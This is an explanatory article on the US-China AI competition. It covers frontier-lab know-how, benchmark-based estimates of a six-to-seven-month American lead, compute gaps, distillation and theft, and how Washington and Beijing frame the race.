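# The US-China AI race and the role of frontier-lab know-how in state competition

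## What frontier-lab know-how is and how large the American lead is

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence, and as of December 2026 the United States is ahead. Its best models come from a handful of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and SpaceX's AI division close behind. Analysts call these companies frontier labs because they train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Their main Chinese rivals are the internet giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and a group of startups, of which DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are the best known abroad.

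The American lead comes partly from hardware and partly from know-how, which is what a lab knows about building models that others do not. Know-how includes unpublished methods, code, data recipes, system designs and the skill of the lab's staff. It is often much easier to copy than to develop. A lab may use months of computing time on failed experiments before it finds a method that works, and a rival who learns the method can skip the failures. This is the main reason governments have begun to treat the private engineering knowledge of a few companies as a strategic asset.

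### How labs build a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the large first stage of training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, which predicts the next fragment of each passage. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge and can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant or a programmer.

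Labs in both countries pretrain on largely the same material, because it comes mostly from the public internet. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and that Chinese platforms block outside crawlers and have little incentive to trade data with one another. The common belief that China's size gives it a data advantage therefore seems weak, at least for pretraining.

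Post-training makes the model useful. Developers once relied mainly on people to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. Much of the work is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets a task with a checkable result, such as a maths problem or a program that must pass its tests, lets the model try repeatedly, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to success. Imitating a stronger model is less wasteful, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains, but a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures that Qian cites, that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with the share for pretraining, whose raw material everybody shares, falling from 67% to 7%.

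Deployment, the last step, means running the finished model for users. American labs mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Most Chinese developers make their best models open-weight, meaning anyone may download the weights. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, notes that this has made Chinese models popular worldwide, including in the United States, but is a hard way to earn money.

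The inputs are compute, data, people and methods. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run models, and it depends mostly on the number and quality of chips. A lab whose methods reach the same result with half the calculation has in effect doubled its chips. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which is often listed as a Chinese advantage. Qian argues that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

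### The kinds of know-how and how each leaves a lab

The term "algorithmic secrets" usually refers to unpublished training methods. For example, in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published their scores but not how it trained them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing how it was trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's release had already shown every competitor that such models could be built, which was valuable in itself.

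ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) also lists less orderly ways for methods to get out, including spies, researchers' blog posts and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. It calls the whole process "drafting", a term from professional cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. Similarly, a lab a few months behind can adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved.

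Data recipes specify which text to train on, in what mixture, and which exercises to set during post-training. One sign of their value is that companies that give away their models still withhold the recipes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, similarly distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code so that others can replicate or modify the work. Nvidia's Nemotron models, his main example of a release between the two, include only part of their data.

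A good part of this know-how spreads through ordinary commerce. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest specialised datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. According to ChinaTalk, these often go on sale more widely some months later, at far lower prices. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another. This recovers much of the other model's skill without revealing the expensive methods that produced it.

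Another kind of know-how is the engineering of clusters and chip systems, which makes thousands of processors work as one machine. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes how Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is trying to improve the power of each chip, the number of chips it can join in a single high-speed system, and the software that determines how much of that hardware does useful work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, considers software a serious bottleneck and describes the tools around Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Chip suppliers hold much of this knowledge, so labs' secrets are only part of it. Companies lose it when engineers change jobs or someone steals design documents. Chinese firms lose it too. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware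 Claims* (Tech Buzz China, August 2026) analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed in detail his company's computing infrastructure, its training and deployment, and Huawei's systems.

Weights are a finished product more than a piece of knowledge, but labs guard them in the same way and for a stronger reason, because whoever holds the file can run the model. Weights leave a lab through theft or deliberate release. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a size of about 1.56 terabytes for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A thief would still need a lot of hardware to run it, since Mozilla's setup for serving Kimi K3 lists 64 or more AI chips. The file also reveals little about how its makers produced it, so stolen weights give a rival one model and only limited help with the next.

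Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down. An experienced engineer may be able to judge whether a training run that has suddenly gone wrong will recover or needs a restart, or which of ten promising small experiments will still work at a hundred times the size. Little of this knowledge is in documents, so it spreads mainly when one lab hires from another, and a single departing researcher probably takes only a share of what a team can do together. Chinese labs that want to recruit from American ones face a pay gap, and Qian considers the chip shortage just as discouraging because it leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas. None of the estimates of the lead discussed below quantifies tacit knowledge.

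### Turning test scores into months

People usually state the lead as a number of months, the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and the best Chinese model reaching it. Estimating that number requires combining the results of many tests on one scale and then converting distance on that scale into time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with scores attached. It relies on item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. Each model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a steepness a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The formula is

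expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half. Epoch fits all the unknowns at once to all the published scores, so a model that has taken only some of the tests still gets a value for C. It then stretches the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, stands at 150.

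The lag of a Chinese model can be estimated in two ways, and for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both give about seven months. Kimi came out on November 6, 2025, and scored about 145 in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. The first estimate uses the release date of the first American model to score higher. That was OpenAI's o3, which scored about 147 and was released on April 16, 2025, so the lag is 204 days, or a little under seven months. The second estimate uses Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Kimi scored five points below GPT-5, or a little over four months of progress at that rate. This puts it level with the frontier of about the start of April 2025, roughly seven months before its release.

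The two methods agree here because American releases came close together in the spring of 2025, but they can disagree. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes that models arrive at irregular intervals and almost never have the same score. Matching a Chinese model with the next higher-scoring American one makes the lag too short, and matching it with the next lower-scoring one makes the lag too long, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking is about 143 to 147.

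Epoch finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. More recent estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months for late 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) cites an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

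Epoch AI (2026) gives a smaller figure, finding that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. This compares open models with closed ones, whatever their country, over only a few months. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months. For 8 points to equal four months, scores at the frontier must have risen by about two points a month in early 2026. The same gap in points can therefore represent different amounts of time, depending on how fast the leading models are improving.

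The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested Kimi K3 together on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier systems. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July on a general estimate by UK AISI that Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025.

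The most recent measurement of the lead is also the smallest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Measuring at release therefore gives the lag at its shortest. Matching each open model with the next closed model at or above its score also shortens the measured lag.

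Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment told the Hindustan Times (*China is having another AI moment*, June 2026) that Chinese labs appear to teach to the test, possibly without meaning to. This can happen without cheating because published questions and close copies of them spread across the internet and into training data. CAISI's eight-month figure is close to the private results, which is some reason to take the larger figures seriously.

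| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| NDTV, on UK AISI | Chinese open-weight and closed models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
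| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

The best single estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is probably six to seven months, though a careful estimate could be three months or nine.

Percentages are much less informative. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 28%. Raschka reports scores of 368 and 337 for the same two models on the firm's Progress Index, a gap of 8%. The size of the percentage depends on the scale and the choice of tests, and it doesn't measure how long the follower would need to catch up.

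### What the months leave out

All of these figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months while Chinese labs seem to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to correct for this. The two months are one author's guess, but the lead does seem larger than release dates suggest. This matters particularly for state competition, since a government may care more about the models a lab has internally than about those the public can buy.

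Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's measure in July but ninth by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Mozilla, using data from September 1, put the best open model only three points behind the leading closed model. In November, Tom's Hardware forecast that the gap might widen to nine months as Washington cuts off access to rented chips and American labs crack down on distillation.

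Price and use give a different view of who is ahead. The best open model in Mozilla's comparison cost 60% as much as the leader. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's count. But closed providers took 96% of what customers spent on models there between May and September 2025, and 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A country could trail by seven months in capability and still supply much of the world's everyday AI, which benchmarks don't measure.

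### The compute gap

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the compute Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole, which seems to be a looser version of the same estimate.

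The gap in chip production is wider still. Somala and Bye multiply performance per chip by the number of chips and find that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei. 80,000 Hours puts American output of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. Chinese labs have more computing power than those ratios imply because they buy, smuggle and above all rent American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

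Nobody outside the companies can count the chips directly, so analysts have to estimate the number. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates it for one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, because cooling limits how much power a building can safely use. They estimated that four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Visible vapour and the blur of turning fans helped show which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that each running building held the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened, which gave a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

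Cottier and Bye compare chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100. The part of Horinger that is running has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the upper end of its interval. Their search of other Chinese sites found only two that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

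Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity that the company alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 21 times as many as the running part of Horinger. But one site is a poor proxy for China's total compute, which is spread over many. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also counts in H100-equivalents, argues that the US government needs a Know Your Customer scheme or something similar to enforce its existing policies and learn how others get around them. Such a scheme would require suppliers to check who their customers are.

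China is closer behind the United States than its supply of compute would predict. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. The measured lead is about half that, which is what the estimate would predict if Chinese labs had four times as many chips as they do. The institute attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation, a figure it had to calibrate on scarce evidence. ChinaTalk suspects that the total borrowed from American labs is somewhat larger, once resold training data, stolen secrets and overheard ideas are included. It doubts that superior Chinese efficiency explains much, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. Hindustan Times, by contrast, calls much of China's progress homegrown, although it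 also quotes an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the gap could almost double without distillation.

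## How Washington and Beijing describe the competition

American officials describe a race that one country will win. Chinese planning documents present AI mainly as a way to modernise industry and rely less on foreign technology. Researchers disagree about which description fits what the two states actually do, and some doubt that "race" is the right word. The dispute matters for know-how because a lead of six or seven months is worth far more in a contest that one country can win outright than in ordinary commercial rivalry.

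### The American plan

The main American document is the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and must win it, as it won the space race. The introduction does not name China or mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks.

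The three officials say that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. They don't define an ecosystem, but the plan's chapter on diplomacy indicates what they mean. The administration proposes there to export the whole American "technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warns that countries left without it will turn to America's rivals. Sacks put it more simply in a quotation published by Transformer, an AI policy publication, in its May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He said that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This definition makes the comparison with the space race awkward, because shares of the world market can always change, whereas the Moon landing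 settled the space race on a known date.

Several recommendations follow from this view of winning. The administration sees slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care, as a bigger obstacle than the supply of good models. It wants the military and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how fast American and rival security services adopt AI. It also wants leading American open-weight models, because businesses and universities around the world might adopt them as standards. This seems at odds with the government's aim of keeping every technical advantage at home, although the plan leaves the decision about releasing weights to each developer.

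The White House asks for much more protection of chips than of know-how. It recommends location checks on advanced chips, new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs or other pressure on allies who sell products that American companies may not. It makes only one recommendation on lab security, which is that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to help them protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The recommendation sets no standard, deadline or budget, and requires nothing of the companies. For data centres that run AI for the military and the intelligence agencies, the administration wants new technical standards strong enough to resist the most capable state attackers. Those standards would protect the models the government uses, but each company would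 still decide how to protect the methods behind them.

### What American officials said in 2026

Trump's statements since then have described the stakes as higher without adding much detail. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reported that he cast AI as the key to future military and economic supremacy at a White House meeting in March 2026. In August, he said the US was ahead "by a lot", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) quoted him as saying on September 13 that "whoever wins AI, wins", as he brushed aside calls to slow AI development. Vladimir Putin said nearly the same in 2017, when he predicted that the leader in AI would become the leader of the world, though neither man explained what the winner would be able to do.

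"By a lot" overstates a lead that most careful estimates put at well under a year. PolitiFact collected other opinions when it examined an earlier version of the claim in January. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match the best new American model in six to 18 months, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put Chinese models six months behind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and the case for blocking those sales is weaker if the gap looks small.

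One White House page, *Lead the World in SI*, credits Trump with "accelerating innovation in super intelligence" and launching a "national SI strategy". Superintelligence normally means AI far beyond human ability, but "SI" here looks more like a new label for AI than a new aim, because the page goes on to discuss red tape, supply chains and the private sector, much as the Action Plan does.

The administration's list of achievements gives a better idea of its priorities. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet from June 2026, lists what the president had done on AI since returning to office. The first five items are the repeal of Biden's AI policies, the Action Plan, an order against ideological bias in the models the government uses, an order against inconsistent state laws, and a national cyber strategy.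 As the fact sheet describes them, three of the five are about removing rules from American companies.

Democrats use the language of the race too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Joe Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. It also quotes a Senate hearing that May, at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. But the two administrations defined winning differently. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials came to think that the first country to build AGI might gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to slow China by denying it chips. Several of Trump's advisers reject that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For this administration, winning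 therefore largely means exports.

### The Chinese documents

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, the country's best-known AI strategy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists among its aims global leadership in AI technology by 2030 and "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society". Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan, and the 2030 date still appears in American assessments. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, cited the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment in testimony to Congress. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) gives China's goal as "world dominance" by 2030. The Action Plan also describes America's own goal as dominance.

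The documents Beijing has issued since are more practical. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in 2025, takes its name and approach from Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to bring the internet into existing industries. It is meant to spread AI through the economy, raise growth and help with demographic problems. Transformer calls it the most comprehensive blueprint of China's AI strategy and found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning body, took a similar view in the *People's Daily*, comparing AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Sheehan told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

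The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, mentions general AI. In Transformer's translation, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". "Explore" is a cautious verb, and Transformer's article concludes that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also less loaded than the English one, since it can equally mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a tool with many uses. The mention still matters because Five-Year Plans shape industrial priorities, public investment and what local governments do (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). A provincial official who wants to fund an AGI institute can now cite the plan.

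Beijing is much more firmly committed to self-reliance. The 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans made technological self-reliance a national priority, and a 2024 party resolution on reform set out how China should overcome its technological chokepoints. Openness supports the same aim, because a Chinese company can run or alter an open-weight model without a foreign supplier's permission. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese policy documents consistently link openness to self-reliance, common technical standards, and growing a large developer community. The 14th Five-Year Plan encouraged open-source communities, and the AI Plus document calls for "a thriving open-source ecosystem".

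Beijing offers the same openness abroad. Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month as the American plan. It calls for "global solidarity" to develop AI while ensuring its "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", and for shared technical standards. It also encourages cross-border collaboration on open-source projects and lower barriers to using AI. At the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping again urged the world to embrace "openness, cooperation and sharing", in Jin and colleagues' translation.

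Each government wants other countries to build on its technology, though China presents its plan as cooperation and the United States presents its export programme as an alliance. The two plans are more alike than the speeches suggest. Both governments want AI used in ordinary industries, see open models as a way to gain influence, and want to write the standards.

The United States does not have a clear lead in the size of its AI ecosystem, the measure the American plan uses. American models earn most of the money, as the OpenRouter spending figures indicated, but Chinese open models have spread widely. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers work with Chinese-origin open models at broadly similar rates. American patents, however, rarely mention these models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in legal documents, which would mean that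 patents understate how much American business uses them.

### Whether frontier leadership decides power

When the White House released its AI Action Plan, Sacks said that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). On April 16, 2026, Mahmood told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that many people expect AI to be the most important technology of the century. He argued that the trade secrets, capabilities and hardware China takes from American companies strengthen its economy and armed forces, and that China will rely increasingly on theft because it lacks the capital, talent and chips to win fairly.

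Mahmood's evidence is stronger on the theft than on the stakes. His most vivid example is his claim that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons systems powered by Chinese AI. The news reports he cites are instead about Chinese firms marketing satellite intelligence on American forces. This is still worrying, but it seems to have little to do with who has the best language model.

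*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing, the stronger argument that Mahmood leaves mostly implicit, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine holds that AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research. Whoever gets there first will improve its models faster, the better models will speed up the research again, and a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. The leader will then use its models for military purposes such as hacking, drone swarms and missile defence good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. This will let it disable its rivals' AI programmes, by threat or by attack, with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays popularised this view, wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

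If the doctrine is right, the American lead may be the most valuable thing the country has, and a lab's unpublished methods deserve the same protection as weapons designs. Most of the argument rests on the claim that the lead will grow by itself, which it has not done so far. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers a period in which models improved enormously, and recent estimates are about the same. But the doctrine predicts a widening gap only once AI does much of the research, and The Straits Times reports that AI systems began to improve themselves with minimal human help in 2026, so the past record is weak evidence against the doctrine. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, the best-known critic of the race story, considers it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes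 a more doubtful Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry, who thinks the competition has no clear end point and neither side is likely to gain a decisive advantage.

The American government does not act as if it believes the doctrine that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest. The Action Plan treats denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security, yet by December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The sales make very little sense under that doctrine, but more sense as part of a race for market share. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

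Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* puts American private investment in AI at nearly $300 billion in 2025 and direct federal AI contracts at a little over $7 billion in 2026. By the time of Mahmood's testimony, CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. Mahmood counts at least 21 tasks that the Action Plan and a Commerce Department announcement gave it. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, but the administration has left the work to companies.

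Mahmood departs furthest from the Action Plan on lab security. Congress had already told the Pentagon to draw up security standards for AI companies, but only for military contractors and with no deadline. Mahmood asked for standards within months and suggested applying them to every large American developer. In effect, an ally of the administration was telling Congress that voluntary cooperation would not be enough, and Mahmood is right about that if the stakes are anything like what Trump says.

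### Several races on different tracks

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing along different axes from American companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching AGI. Elsewhere he names the Chinese axes as efficiency, adoption and physical integration, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and machines. He attributes the difference to the constraints on Chinese industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. In June 2026 he discussed why the two countries chose different strategies on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* with Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman.

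Investment figures support him. Zhipu (now Z.ai) has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Scientific opinions differ too. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think a true AGI would have to interact with the physical world, which may help explain the interest in robots. The Straits Times reports that American firms made many of the biggest advances in robotics but that Chinese companies now lead the push to sell humanoid robots. China also controls about 80% of several critical layers of the hardware supply chain for these robots. It could win the humanoid robot market even if its models stay months behind on language benchmarks.

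Chinese state spending is the best test of Chan's view, but Mahmood interprets it differently. China has covered up to half the power costs of some large data centre operators and has reportedly begun giving businesses vouchers for computing time in state data centres. Mahmood calls these "early steps toward nationalization". He warns that Beijing could next force its companies to pool their chips and researchers, and notes that, by one estimate, all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

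But the vouchers spread computing power among many smaller firms rather than pooling it for one giant project. Reuters reported that the cheap electricity was meant to promote Chinese chips. Beijing's published goals of adoption and self-reliance explain both measures. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to centralise compute, which any serious state project to build AGI would need.

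A good objection to Chan's view is that China may be on a different track mainly because it lacks the chips and capital to follow the American one. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese labs to put all their resources into scale. If so, the difference might disappear once Chinese labs have enough chips. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective. The idea of several races therefore describes Chinese government policy well, but it is less accurate about the ambitions of Chinese labs.

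Ferguson (2026), in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, separates a race between a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers, and considers both barely controlled. Much of the urgency in Washington may come from the race between companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI would be trying to outdo each other even if China had no AI industry. The United States and China are also in an ordinary military competition that does not depend on AGI. The Straits Times reports that at least seven Chinese university labs that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Mahmood cites research on the Chinese military's wish to use AI for command, surveillance and targeting, including the detection of American ships and submarines.

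### Who tells the story of a race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Chan. He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now, but argue that most influential Chinese policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, that China's top leaders have not made it a national target, and that nobody has found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the idea of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

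Several groups have gained from the story of a US-China AI race. An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the story back to 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China and later won large contracts, though the article doesn't show that the warnings were the reason. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety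 tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and connects it with every one of the company's proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes the same use of China in arguments over copyright and expresses doubt that a race to AGI is under way.

Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia would like to supply them. Politicians who accept that there is a race must still choose between selling chips to China and withholding them.

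None of this proves the story false, since people with a financial interest in a warning are sometimes right. Some critics also have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the institutions that shaped Biden's policy. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it, although the first one it quoted was from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm.

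*Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that China's internal policy debates are opaque, so scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from public messages and successive revisions of rules. A secret AGI programme would not appear in a public plan such as AI Plus, but it would need chips, buildings and researchers on a scale that would be hard to hide. Satellite estimates have found no Chinese data centres close to the scale of the largest American ones. The evidence that the Chinese state is not currently sprinting to AGI therefore seems fairly strong, but it is much weaker evidence about what the state will do later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

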